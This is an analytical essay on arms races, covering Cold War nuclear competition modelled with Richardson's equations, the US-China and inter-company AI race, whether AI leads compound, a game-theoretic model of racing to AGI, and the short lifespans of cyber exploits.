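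Russia and China jointly condemned Golden Dome as destabilising in May 2025, but both had been preparing for much better American defences long before Trump announced it. In 2018 Vladimir Putin presented Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile, and Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, as an answer to the American withdrawal from the missile defence treaty sixteen years earlier. Both are designed to avoid missile defences, and Russia said in October 2025 that it had tested them. In 2021 China tested a weapon that travelled most of the way around the world in orbit before gliding to its target, and it has also greatly expanded its arsenal.

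### Having enough and expecting to keep it

Governments that could already retaliate kept spending partly because a missile submarine takes many years to design and build and then serves for decades. A planner in 1970 therefore had to consider what would survive in 1990. If there is a 5 per cent chance each year that a rival discovers how to find most of a country's submarines, the chance of that happening within twenty years is 64 per cent, even though the government can be almost certain of its second strike this year.

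By the early 1970s, the superpowers had reached the sufficiency point for deterring an attack on themselves, and the critics whom Avey reviews all accept that nuclear weapons have made major war less likely. Each superpower could still reasonably fear that a rival's invention would push it below that point, and no number of warheads could rule that out. This fear justified hiding and protecting weapons much better than it justified aiming thousands of new warheads at the other side's silos. Those warheads made the rival less confident of its own second strike, which gave it the same reason to keep building.

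## Whether rivals or domestic interests drive arms races

If the superpowers kept building weapons because each threatened the other's forces, their arms race was a case of action and reaction. But a country may also build because its air force wants a bigger budget, its factories need orders or its president faces an election. The two kinds of buildup look much the same from outside, but a government that is only reacting to its rival should stop when the rival stops, while one under pressure at home has no such reason to stop.

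### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist and pacifist, described an arms race with a pair of equations. In the simplest version, both states have the same characteristics:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = kx − ay + g

Here x and y are the two states' levels of armament, and dx/dt is the rate at which x changes. The number k measures how strongly a state reacts to its rival's arms, and a measures how much the burden of its own arms holds it back. The term g covers whatever makes it arm regardless of the rival's arsenal. Richardson called g "grievances" and was thinking of hostility between nations, but it can also stand for pressure from generals, contractors or voters.

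Suppose a is 1 and g is 10. If k is 0, neither state reacts to the other and each settles at 10 units. If k is 0.6, each settles at 25, because the rival's 25 units add 15 to the original pressure of 10, and the burden of 25 units offsets the total. The general formula for this level is g/(a − k), so the level rises steeply as k approaches 1 and is 100 when k is 0.9. If k is above 1, both arsenals grow without limit.

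Two states with 25 units each might also have a k of 0 and a g of 25. Nobody could tell from the totals which values applied, but if one state cut its arsenal to 10 and kept it there, the other's response would show it. The other state would come down to 16 if k were 0.6 and g were 10, but would stay at 25 if k were 0 and g were 25.

Domestic pressure in one state can also enlarge its rival's arsenal. If k is 0.6 and g rises from 10 to 20 in one state only, that state's arsenal settles at about 41 units. Its rival's grows from 25 to about 34, although the rival's own politics have not changed.

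### McNamara's speech and Wohlstetter's reply

McNamara gave the best-known account of action and reaction in his San Francisco speech of September 1967. Michael Krepon quotes the main passages in Arms Control Wonk's *Action, Reaction* (2014). McNamara argued that, whatever the two governments intended, a nuclear buildup by either, or even a realistic possibility of one, would "necessarily trigger reactions on the other side".

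Part of the reason was how planners dealt with uncertainty. McNamara said that security depended on assuming a "worst plausible case" about an aggressor's capabilities and intentions. If both sides do this, the weapons each buys as a precaution give the other a reason to buy more. Suppose k is 0.6 but each state overestimates the other's arsenal by half. They then behave as if k were 0.9, and settle at 100 units instead of 25.

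McNamara's main example was missile defence. In the speech (*McNamara Announces ABM Deployment*, U.S. Department of Defense, 1967), he said that a heavy system protecting the whole United States would strongly motivate the Soviet Union to add enough offensive weapons to cancel it out. He also announced a $5 billion missile defence against China. According to a press report at the time, *U.S. to Build Missile Defense but Still Wants Arms Controls*, he spent nearly three-quarters of the speech on the Soviet-American balance and warned against a "foolish and feckless" new arms race. Morton Halperin, who had worked for him at the Pentagon, later attributed the decision to deploy to bureaucratic and domestic politics. The Joint Chiefs and powerful members of Congress wanted a missile defence, and President Johnson had an election coming. McNamara himself came closer to a domestic explanation than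 to action and reaction when he spoke of a "mad momentum" in nuclear weaponry, by which he meant that a weapon that works well attracts pressure from many directions to buy far too many.

Albert Wohlstetter replied in "Is There a Strategic Arms Race?", published in *Foreign Policy* in 1974. If exaggerated fears had driven the competition, American forecasts of Soviet forces should have been too high. Wohlstetter compared the forecasts that secretaries of defence gave Congress between 1962 and 1972 with what the Soviet Union later deployed, and found them repeatedly too low. American spending on strategic forces had also been falling since the early 1960s. By 1976, adjusted for inflation, it was less than a quarter of its level in the 1950s.

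The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development, 1960-72* supports him on the forecasts. Analysts in the 1960s underestimated the number of Soviet intercontinental missile launchers by about as much as their predecessors had overestimated it, although the later error was a much smaller share of the force.

This is strong evidence that worst-case forecasts did not drive American decisions in the later 1960s, but weaker evidence against action and reaction in general. The overestimates came in the late 1950s, when the United States was starting its large missile programmes. Spending is also a poor measure of the forces it buys, since the number of American strategic warheads roughly doubled in the 1970s while budgets were low. And a state that underestimates its rival still reacts to the forces it can see. In the model, if each side underestimates the other by a third, they settle at about 17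 units, compared with 25 if their estimates are accurate and 10 if neither reacts.

Critics of McNamara often quote Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, who said of the Soviet Union in 1979, "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build". In *The "Action-Reaction" Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities*, Trachtenberg, Dodge and Payne (2021) use the remark to argue that American restraint did not lead to Soviet restraint. But a country that is behind can react to its rival and still keep building while the rival cuts. Suppose one state has 10 units and the other cuts from 40 to 30. With k at 0.6, the weaker state's rate of growth falls from 24 to 18, but it keeps building. According to the CIA's history, analysts had failed to recognise how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or exceed American missile deployments, which suggests that the Soviets were catching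 up.

Trachtenberg and his co-authors oppose the view that American programmes usually started each round, relying partly on interviews with former officials, some of whom had helped run those programmes. But they accept that the two sides influenced each other, and suggest, for example, that American air defences may have led the Soviet Union to emphasise bombers less. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig 2008) describes how Soviet modernisation in the 1970s made Americans feel increasingly vulnerable. The Pentagon's own history of the competition found "complex patterns of mutual influence", which seems fair.

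### Generals, factories and elections

Some of the best evidence for domestic causes is Soviet. A 1995 study for the Pentagon, quoted by Trachtenberg and colleagues, concluded that the Soviet Union responded to American technological advances, but that the number of its weapons grew mainly because its huge defence industry needed steady production. Kremlin politics also mattered. According to the CIA, Nikita Khrushchev kept defence spending fairly stable by building up nuclear forces while cutting the army, though this met growing opposition from the military. The leaders who overthrew him in 1964 expanded both the army and the nuclear forces.

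In the United States, the armed services competed for nuclear missions and the money that came with them. In 1959 the Air Force received nearly half of the defence budget. Kent, in *Thinking About America's Defense*, recalls that the Navy and Army fiercely resisted a proposal to put the Navy's Polaris submarines under the Strategic Air Command. Such rivalry doesn't always lead to a larger arsenal. When the Navy argued for minimum deterrence with Polaris, it was promoting its own weapons but also arguing for fewer bombers.

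Elections also influenced the arms race. The supposed missile gap in the Soviet Union's favour was a prominent issue in the 1960 presidential campaign. In the WGBH interview *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise*, McNamara recalled that the Air Force and the CIA had estimated the balance differently. By late 1961 American intelligence had established that the gap was in America's favour. Yet in December 1962 McNamara advised Kennedy to take the estimated requirement for strategic forces and "double it and buy it". He wanted insurance against uncertainty, and no particular Soviet deployment explains the doubling.

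The stock of short-range nuclear weapons in Europe may be the clearest case of a number without a military basis. Officials planned a vast expansion in the 1950s, and the weapons were already arriving when McNamara took office. He said in WGBH's *Nuclear vs. Conventional Deterrent in Europe* that the original planners had chosen a very high figure arbitrarily. The United States cut the stock to 7,000, then to 6,000 in 1979 and later to 4,800, and he saw no military rationale for any of these totals.

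Herbert York, who had directed one of the two American nuclear weapons laboratories, blamed "technological exuberance" for overwhelming other considerations in national policy. Contractors also wanted orders, and members of Congress wanted the jobs. These interests made programmes hard to stop, but getting the initial funding required a convincing enemy.

### What the statistics can separate

Since the 1970s, researchers have tried to estimate Richardson's k and g from military budgets. They can test whether a country's spending rises after its rival's does or before elections. They often find that a country's previous budget predicts its next one better than its rival's budget does.

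That result may reflect how long weapons take to build rather than domestic causes. If a government orders submarines because of a rival's programme and pays for them over ten years, only the first year's spending looks like a reaction. In the other nine, spending follows the previous year's budget. Official Soviet figures also left out most military spending, so researchers had to use outside estimates. Two countries may build at the same time because a technology such as MIRVs has matured, even if neither is reacting to the other. And if McNamara was right that states respond to what a rival might do, a state can react before its rival has acted.

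Historical research has also cast doubt on the idea that states in arms races react to each other out of irrational fear. The encyclopedia entry *Arms Race* describes studies of naval competitions, such as the one between Britain and Germany before the First World War. The studies found that these were calculated contests in which a weaker state tried to gain power and a stronger one defended its position. Each side was reacting to the other without necessarily misunderstanding it.

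The Soviet collapse in 1991 came close to removing one of the Cold War's two rivals, so it offers a rough test of how much rivalry drove the arms race. The American stockpile fell by about half over the next decade, and domestic interests did not prevent it. This suggests that k was well above zero. But the United States still had about 10,000 warheads in 2000, when it faced a much weaker Russia, so g was probably above zero too.

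### Competition with China

American officials clearly see AI as a race against China. Vice President JD Vance has warned that if the United States paused to work on safety, everyone might end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", as Lawfare reports. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, has said that "speed wins" in military AI and that moving too slowly is riskier than using imperfectly aligned systems, whose behaviour does not fully match human intentions.

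But talk of China is also useful in domestic arguments against regulating AI. Senator Ted Cruz cites the race as a reason not to burden American developers with rules. So does Leading the Future, a political fund-raising group backed by OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. The group raised more than $125 million in a year, according to the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*. In May 2026 President Trump postponed an order creating voluntary government reviews of advanced models, saying he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. Politico attributed the delay to opposition from David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, which could also be true.

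Export controls are better evidence of rivalry than speeches are, because they reduce American chip companies' sales. But they benefit American AI developers by leaving their Chinese competitors with fewer chips. In May 2026 Anthropic, a leading developer, called for tighter controls to "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months. A purely domestic explanation would have to show why the developers' interests prevailed over the chipmakers'.

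Uncertainty may make governments react more strongly. In her chapter of the book by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps points out that satellites can count missiles, but progress in AI is hidden in data, private code and computing clusters. States that cannot see what a rival has tend to assume the worst. Companies also have their own timetables, so a commercial misstep could cause an escalation that neither government planned. Kreps therefore thinks a fast and fairly open race to AGI would be safer than a slow and secretive one. She suggests that rivals could follow each other's progress through published test results and records of computing use.

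Openness would help if governments now overestimate each other, but it is less clear that a faster race would. Kreps acknowledges that a state that reveals its progress while its rival hides could be at a disadvantage, and a faster race would make that disadvantage more worrying. Uncertainty about a rival's progress is also much greater for work that its laboratories have not released. Anyone can test a released model, which is partly why experts can estimate the American lead at all.

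### Is military AI an arms race?

Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that AI competition was not an arms race. He used the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition, which requires abnormally fast growth in two or more countries' military spending, caused by their rivalry rather than domestic forces. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at more than 10 per cent. Scharre cited an estimate that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in the 2020 financial year, about 0.7 per cent of its budget.

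Private spending is now far larger than that figure. Ferguson assumes that Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle will invest between $4 trillion and $9 trillion over five years, or $800 billion to $1.8 trillion a year. Even if the Pentagon's AI spending had grown tenfold since 2020, to $50 billion, it would be only 3 to 6 per cent of that annual investment. Most of the money is therefore going into things other than weapons, as Scharre had already observed of private investment.

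The same example shows a weakness in Wallace's test. A tenfold increase in six years is growth of 47 per cent a year, but it would have raised a $700 billion defence budget by only about 1 per cent a year. Two militaries could therefore be racing hard in AI without either budget looking abnormal. Military spending has also become harder to separate from commercial spending. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* says that profit drives innovation in AI and that the leading companies are not building weapons. But the American military used Anthropic's Claude models alongside Palantir's Maven targeting system in its 2026 war against Iran, so commercial investment can also improve military capability.

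Scharre did expect a dangerous competition in speed. If one side's machines can make decisions faster than people can, the other side may feel it has to automate too, until neither government fully controls the fighting. In Richardson's terms, k could be high for this use of AI even if total military spending on AI stays small.

He also warned that militaries might skip tests to get systems into service before a rival. His historical example, however, involved domestic pressure. Because of their schedule, the developers of the V-22 Osprey aircraft ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic effect. That effect later caused a crash that killed 19 people. The programme's manager said meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than completing the tests.

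### The race between companies

Ferguson describes two AI races going on at once, one between the United States and China and the other between about five companies, possibly as few as two or as many as a dozen. He thinks only money and physical limits, such as the supply of chips and electricity, now restrain either race.

The companies react to each other much as Richardson's states do. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher and a contributor to the book by Kreps and colleagues, notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all said in their safety policies that they might relax their safeguards if others did. In 2023 companies sometimes held back a finished model for many months, but by 2025 they typically gave outside testers between a few days and a few weeks. Brundage attributes some of the change to better procedures and some to competition.

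An American AI company's closest rival is usually another American company. If Chinese progress stopped tomorrow, OpenAI could still lose customers to Anthropic and Google. Investors add to the pressure because they expect a return on money already spent. Competition with China gives these companies a good argument against regulation, but it is probably not their main reason for building the next model.

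### If governments had enough

A commercial race could therefore continue after both governments had all the AI they needed for their security. When McNamara stopped at 1,000 Minuteman launchers, Boeing had no other buyer for the missiles. AI companies have millions of other customers, so they could keep making better models even if a government stopped buying them.

Ferguson hopes that an agreement between the superpowers would also make the companies behave less ruthlessly. Such an agreement would take away one of their arguments against regulation, but they would still be competing for the same customers.

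If commercial AI keeps improving, governments might also not have enough military capability for long. If new commercial models gave a rival better drones or jammers, a government that had been satisfied with its own would have to improve them. To stay at an agreed level, the two governments would have to restrain their companies as well as their armed forces, perhaps through limits like those some companies have proposed.

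The commercial race could also end first. Ferguson calculates that an investment of $9 trillion would need about $900 billion in annual profit, which implies annual revenue of about $2.7 trillion. If investors stopped expecting such returns, the companies would have to cut back, and Washington and Beijing would have to decide whether to pay for the next generation of models themselves. How much they were willing to pay would be better evidence of rivalry than what they now say about each other.

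## Whether advantages in AI accumulate

A government would have the most reason to keep paying for better AI if being ahead now made it easier to be ahead later. Resources are cumulative when having some makes it easier to gain or protect more. In his 2018 MIT lecture notes, *Military Power and the Causes of War*, the political scientist Stephen Van Evera argues that the more cumulative resources are, the greater the risk of war.

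Suppose a state loses a border province with a steelworks. If the winner turns the steel into tanks and uses them to take the next province, the state could eventually lose its independence rather than just one province. Both sides will fight hard over every province if they believe the steel matters this much, even if they are wrong. According to *Causes of War*, the MIT Security Studies Program's summary of Van Evera's book, states today can rarely use one conquest to achieve another, but policymakers often mistakenly believe they can.

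### When conquest paid

Nazi Germany is the clearest modern case of a state using the gains from conquest to make further conquests. Three of the ten armoured divisions it used against France in 1940 had vehicles taken from Czechoslovakia. After paying for the occupation, it extracted an average of about a third of the pre-war output of its main conquests in western and central Europe.

In *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996), the political scientist Peter Liberman examined five occupations of industrial societies and concluded that a sufficiently ruthless occupier could profit. He thought modern economies made this easier, because people who don't grow their own food have to work for whoever controls the supply, and because computers and cameras help the police as well as the resistance.

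In *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest*, Brooks (1999) objects that Liberman's choice of cases favours his conclusion. A country that is easy to conquer, as France was in 1940, may also be easy to control afterwards. Liberman's only postwar case is the Soviet empire in Eastern Europe, which probably drained Moscow's resources. A 1988 report put the Soviet subsidy to its allies there at $17 billion a year.

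Brooks also argues that advanced economies have become less profitable to seize, even if nobody resists. A captured car factory may depend on engines from one country and transmissions from another. Many machines are of little use without the people trained to run them. Investors won't risk money on new ideas where an occupier could confiscate the proceeds, and close supervision tends to discourage invention. These losses matter most in high technology, which is also the most useful industry for making weapons. Brooks reasons mainly from economic theory, since nobody had recently conquered an advanced economy.

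His argument about skilled workers applies less well to AI. Much of what a model has learned is in its weights, a file of numbers that a thief could copy and run without the people who trained the model. The thief would still need chips, and would not get the team building the next model. But theft mostly helps whoever is behind, so if a lead in AI accumulates, it will probably be because of what the leader does with its own systems.

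### How a lead in AI could grow

The most direct way for an advantage in AI to accumulate is for AI to do AI research. A developer with better models can use them to write code, run experiments and find improvements that lead to even better models. This increases its lead only if its rivals lack equally good models, since otherwise they speed up too.

Revenue could have a similar effect, because the company with the best model can attract more customers, spend their money on computing power and train a better model. So far this has not kept any one company in front. Epoch AI, a research group, finds that the record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, but sites used by Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta have each held it at different times. Owners also rent data centres to competitors. Epoch lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1, which belongs to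 SpaceX's AI business.

Customers also supply data. When they correct a model's code or reject its answers, the developer can learn which mistakes to fix. But the developer learns very little from the millionth correction of a common mistake, and a rival can train its own model on the leading model's answers.

Economic growth is the slowest of these channels. If AI raises one country's growth from 2 to 3 per cent a year while an equally large rival stays at 2 per cent, the first economy will be only about 10 per cent larger after ten years and will take about seventy years to become twice as large. A much bigger effect on growth would widen the gap faster, but the rival could also speed up its own growth by buying or copying AI.

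### Reinforcement and diffusion

Let L be the leader's advantage, measured as the percentage by which its AI is more capable than the follower's. A simple model of how it changes is

dL/dt = (r − d)L

Here r is reinforcement, the rate at which a lead helps the leader pull further ahead, and d is diffusion, the rate at which the leader's technology spreads to the follower through copying, trade, theft or publication. The table starts with a lead of 50 per cent.

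| Reinforcement (r) | Diffusion (d) | Lead after 5 years | Lead after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 18% | 7% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 82% | 136% |

With r at 0.3, the leader benefits from being ahead, but the follower copies faster than the leader can pull away, so the gap halves about every three and a half years. With r at 0.6, the gap doubles about every seven years. A fairly small change in either rate can therefore determine whether a lead grows or disappears.

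A lead can also last for years without being self-reinforcing. Suppose the leader's larger economy adds 10 percentage points to its lead every year, whatever its position in AI. With r at 0.3 and d at 0.5, the lead settles at 50 per cent. An observer who saw only that the United States had stayed ahead of China could not distinguish this case from one in which r and d were equal.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

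OpenAI has published the most detailed figures on reinforcement. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), it estimated that in October its agents completed without help 46 per cent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. They succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to serve models. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that by September the agents were producing more than three days of research output for every human day.

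That does not make research four times as fast, because a project still has to wait for the steps that only people can do. On the generous assumption that agents did 46 per cent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would be about 1.85 times as fast as before. For a rival seven months behind, whose agents did 23 per cent of the work, it would be 1.3 times as fast. The leader would then progress about 40 per cent faster than the rival, which could widen the gap considerably if it lasted.

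The tasks that agents can't yet do may be the ones that matter most. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) describes a test based on two unpublished AI papers, whose authors wrote down their main research questions. Leading agents tried to answer these questions with thousands of dollars' worth of computing, but fell short. Earlier tests had mostly used tasks whose success was easy to check, whereas a researcher often has to decide which idea to pursue and when to give up on it. Two papers are a very small sample, and this limit may not last long, since OpenAI's success rate doubled in seven months.

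### China's computing gap

The American lead is much larger in computing power than in models. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, has the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Another Epoch article, from November 2026, puts this at about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch expects the Chinese site to reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s by early 2028. If the capacity of the world's largest data centre kept doubling every seven months, the Chinese site would by then have about 3 per cent of that capacity.

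A single site is a poor measure of a country's total computing power, since China could spread its chips across many sites. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimated that the United States had about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputer performance and China 15 per cent, a ratio of five to one. That estimate is from April 2025, so it leaves out most of the recent construction.

The trend looks different in chip production. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage over Huawei in usable high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, to fall from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028 as Chinese factories expand. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory should grow from nearly threefold to ninefold. Multiplying the two gives a gap in total computing power of roughly 200-fold in 2026 and 100-fold in 2028. Huawei would be catching up in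 relative terms, although the absolute difference could still grow. The relative gap matters more in a contest where the chance of winning depends on the ratio between the two sides.

American policy also strongly affects diffusion. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, calculates that exporting three million H200 chips to China in 2026 would give the country more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028. China's chip shortage is therefore partly a result of export controls, and loosening them could quickly reduce it.

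### How far open models trail

Chinese developers have far fewer chips, but a common estimate reported by Volz and Metz puts their released models only about six months behind. The best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are Chinese, so six months is also a rough estimate of how far open models trail the leaders. Followers can read published research, study the leaders' products and avoid repeating their failed experiments. Some Chinese companies have also used smuggled chips or rented computing power abroad. If computing power alone determined capability, a fivefold disadvantage would probably have produced a longer delay.

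The gap in capability can grow even if the follower's delay stays constant. If the leader's capability doubles every year, a follower six months behind has about 71 per cent of it. If progress speeds up and capability doubles every three months, the same delay leaves the follower with only 25 per cent. Secrecy could also slow diffusion. A developer that kept its best model for its own research would still benefit from it, but rivals could not learn from the model's answers.

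AI may also spread more slowly in specifically military uses. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, Horowitz expected AI to spread quickly among armed forces if they could adapt commercial systems, which would limit the advantage of moving first. He expected systems that came mainly from defence research to be harder to copy. He also thought the cost of computing power might limit the most advanced AI to the richest countries and companies. The six-month estimate is based on commercial models, so it is weak evidence of how long a secret targeting system would take to copy.

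### Racing towards a shared catastrophe

If states believe that the first to build AGI will win everything, they may deploy it even when they expect the result to be terrible. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, sets out this argument in a model with two states. Deploying AGI costs I and turns out safely with probability π, which rises with the time spent on safety research. If it is safe, it is worth V, of which the state that comes second receives a share S. If it is not, both states suffer a loss of D. The expected payoffs are:

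Leading: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Following: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from catastrophe is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a state compares them. Suppose V is 100, D is 1,000, I is 10, the chance of safety is 80 per cent and the second state gets nothing. Leading then has an expected payoff of −130 and following has an expected payoff of −200, so each state would rather lead. If D doubles to 2,000, the payoffs become −330 and −400, and leading is still better by 70.

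Tan calls the range of values in which this happens the "suicide region". With the original numbers, a state prefers leading to following once AGI is worth more than 12.5, but deployment has a positive expected payoff only above 262.5. Doubling the harm from catastrophe raises the second threshold to 512.5 but leaves the first unchanged. A worse catastrophe therefore widens the region without giving either state a reason to hold back. Nuclear deterrence works differently in Tan's account because a state that refrains from a first strike avoids the war, so the more destructive the war would be, the more reason the state has to wait.

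He sets S close to zero because he assumes that the first state to get AGI would dominate the other militarily, economically and politically. The result does not actually need such an extreme assumption:

| Second state's share | Payoff from leading | Payoff from following |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −130 | −200 |
| 25% | −150 | −180 |
| 45% | −166 | −164 |

In this example, following is the better choice only if the second state gets more than about 44 per cent of the prize. Tan's argument could therefore still hold even if coming second were bad but not a total defeat.

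His assumption about what happens when a state waits matters more. The payoff from following assumes that the rival has already deployed. If neither deploys, both get zero, which is much better than −130, so a state confident that its rival would wait should wait too. Tan cites a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which mutual restraint is stable if the harm from unsafe AGI exceeds the advantage of being first. He replies that his own model describes a race already under way, in which each side expects the other to go ahead. But then his result depends largely on that expectation, and evidence that a rival was holding back could change the decision.

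A state's confidence in its own safety work makes the problem worse. If a state thinks its own AGI has an 80 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's has a 60 per cent chance, then in the example with no sharing its loss is 400 if it follows and still 130 if it leads. Both states may believe this about each other, in which case at least one is wrong.

Tan proposes either sharing the prize between the states or making the deployer post a large deposit, which it would forfeit if it deployed without independent safety certification. A planner who counted both states' losses would wait until AGI was worth 512.5. For sharing alone to make the states wait that long, the state that came second would have to receive about 49 per cent of the prize. The deposit would have to be twice the cost of the catastrophe, which Tan admits nobody could pay, though he thinks a smaller deposit would help.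 Monitoring could reassure both sides while AGI was still distant. Near the end, however, the slower state could learn from monitoring that it was about to lose, which could prompt it to deploy an unsafe system.

### A growing lead and a decisive one

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let one actor dominate all others. A lead can grow for a long time without becoming decisive. If r is 0.6 and d is 0.5, a 50 per cent lead takes about 23 years to grow tenfold. For it to grow that much in two years with the same diffusion, r would have to be about 1.65. AI that improved itself very quickly might raise r that far, but the evidence that agents can do many research tasks does not show that it will.

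Even a tenfold increase would not necessarily be decisive. A leader with a 500 per cent advantage has six times its rival's capability. The contest formula used earlier for drone squadrons gives that leader an 86 per cent chance of winning if m is 1. If m is 5, a lead of only 50 per cent gives an 88 per cent chance. How soon a lead becomes decisive therefore depends as much on how strongly AI affects the outcome of a conflict as on how fast the lead grows. A rival's nuclear weapons might also prevent the leader from using its advantage.

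The leader would also need time. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 and did not use that monopoly to dominate the Soviet Union. It had few bombs at first, so the case does not rule out a faster and more complete victory with AI. But the leader would also have to turn better AI into weapons, plans and trained units before its rival caught up, and the country that invents a technology may not be the one that learns to use it best. Britain's navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 but, as Horowitz describes, first saw it as a way to launch spotter planes for its battleships. The American and Japanese navies used carriers as mobile airfields and transformed naval warfare.

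## Cyber capabilities that expire

A military advantage can disappear even if the rival builds nothing. Some capabilities are perishable, meaning they lose their value through use, discovery or the passage of time. The tools states use to break into each other's computers are an example, and governments have used them long enough to show how states compete when they can't stockpile enough and stop.

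### Why cyber tools stop working

Most of these tools depend on a flaw in a piece of software and on access to a computer that runs it. The software's maker may discover the flaw and patch it, or remove it by accident while rewriting the code. The attacker may also lose access if the target changes its passwords, replaces the computer or disconnects it. Using a tool puts it at further risk, because defenders who notice the intrusion can work out how it happened and warn everyone else who runs the same software. An attacker who uses a flaw once may therefore lose it against every target.

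In *A Matter of Time*, Smeets (2018) argues that cyberweapons differ from other weapons in kind as well as in degree because their ability to cause harm is so temporary. He offers six propositions about what makes them transitory. The type of flaw, the type of access and the payload (the part that does the damage) all matter, but he doesn't think technical features explain everything. The target's behaviour also matters, since a company that installs patches every week will close a flaw sooner than one that installs them every year.

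### How long flaws last

The best evidence on how long cyber capabilities last concerns zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws that have no public patch. In the RAND study *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) obtained data from a group they call BUSBY on more than 200 exploits, which are pieces of code that take advantage of such flaws. The data covered 2002 to 2016, and more than half of the flaws were still publicly unknown at the end of that period.

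The exploits had an average life expectancy of 6.9 years after the group first found the flaw. A quarter lasted less than about a year and a half, and another quarter more than nine and a half years. In a typical year, outsiders discovered about 5.7 per cent of the flaws in the stock. Over 90 days the figure was below 1 per cent, but over the 14 years it was 40 per cent. Ablon and Bogart found no characteristic that reliably predicted a long life, though their sample may have been too small to reveal one.

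One group's experience may not be typical, and exploit lifetimes varied even within its stock. The exploits it had bought from outsiders lasted only 1.4 years on average.

A later RAND study for the US Marine Corps found that flaws in some products had much shorter lives. *Quantifying Vulnerability Lifespans for U.S. Marine Corps Joint Cyber Weapons*, by Tierney, Wilson and colleagues, examined 233 flaws from 2014 to 2022. Flaws in mobile phones were usable for an average of 132 days, compared with about three years for business network equipment. These figures probably understate how long a flaw stays usable if it is kept secret, because they include only flaws that were discovered and patched. Each lifespan is also counted from the last major software update before the discovery, which is only a rough guide to when the flaw appeared.

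### Enough as a rate of production

Suppose a state wants to maintain 100 usable cyber capabilities. If a quarter of them expire each year, it must develop 25 new ones a year. If three-quarters expire, it must develop 75. If it stopped developing new ones, it would have about 32 left after four years in the first case, and about six after two years in the second.

More generally, if N is the number of capabilities the state wants and L is their average life in years, the number it must produce each year is

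P = N / L

| Average life | Replacements needed each year for a stock of 100 |
|---|---|
| 6.9 years (Ablon and Bogart's average) | 14 |
| 4 years | 25 |
| 16 months | 75 |
| 1 year | 100 |
| 132 days (phones, in Tierney and colleagues' data) | 277 |

Sufficiency is still possible here, but it is a rate of production instead of a fixed stock. A state that needs 25 new capabilities a year could keep producing 25 for decades, however many its rival had. But the rival can shorten L, the average life of a capability. If better defences cut L from four years to 16 months, the state's stock would fall from 100 to about 33. It would have to triple production to recover, even if the rival had not built a single cyberweapon. Nuclear states face a similar problem when a rival learns to find their submarines, but cyber capabilities can be lost faster because a software company can patch millions of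 machines in a day.

The required stock may also be small. Ablon and Bogart suggested that a few spare vulnerabilities might be enough as backup, because most lasted a long time and others rarely found them. Tierney and colleagues estimated the cost of keeping at least five cyber capabilities working at all times. In their simulation, the Marine Corps would develop 100 over five years for roughly $125 million to $375 million, or $5 million to $15 million a year for each of the five. Even a small, constant requirement can become expensive when lifetimes fall. With the shortest lifetimes they considered, the Marine Corps would need to develop 200, and the cost could reach about $625 million. Their prices were rough estimates based on what a commercial buyer offered for exploits.

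### Persistent engagement

Michael Fischerkeller, Emily Goldman and Richard Harknett think that a changing technology calls for a different strategy from deterrence. Their *Letter to the Editor* in Joint Force Quarterly (2023) summarises the argument of their book, *Cyber Persistence Theory*, that conventional, nuclear and cyber competition each have their own logic. They argue that because computer networks are in constant contact and keep changing, a state has to keep looking for its own weaknesses and its rivals', and act on them before its rivals do. They also argue that threats of retaliation have failed to stop operations below the level of an armed attack, and that such operations can add up to a strategic loss. North Korea, for example, has used digital theft to fund the missile programme that American interceptors are supposed to counter.

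In *Cyber Persistence*, a presentation to the US National Academies, Harknett (2017) had already warned that America's adversaries seemed to understand this better than its own strategists did. In 2018 US Cyber Command, which runs the military's cyber operations, adopted an approach called persistent engagement. American teams have since worked on networks in countries such as Montenegro and Ukraine to learn how Russian hackers operate, and used what they learned to protect American systems. In terms of the formula, much of this work is meant to shorten the life of Russia's capabilities.

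Persistent engagement has no obvious stopping point. *Persistent Engagement in Cyberspace Is a Strategic Imperative*, published in The National Interest, says that security rests on "seizing and sustaining the initiative". Two rivals can't both have the initiative against each other, although both can have a secure second strike, so the strategy treats cyber power as a relative capability. Goldman, one of its proponents, works at Cyber Command, which is a reason to want outside evidence that the strategy works.

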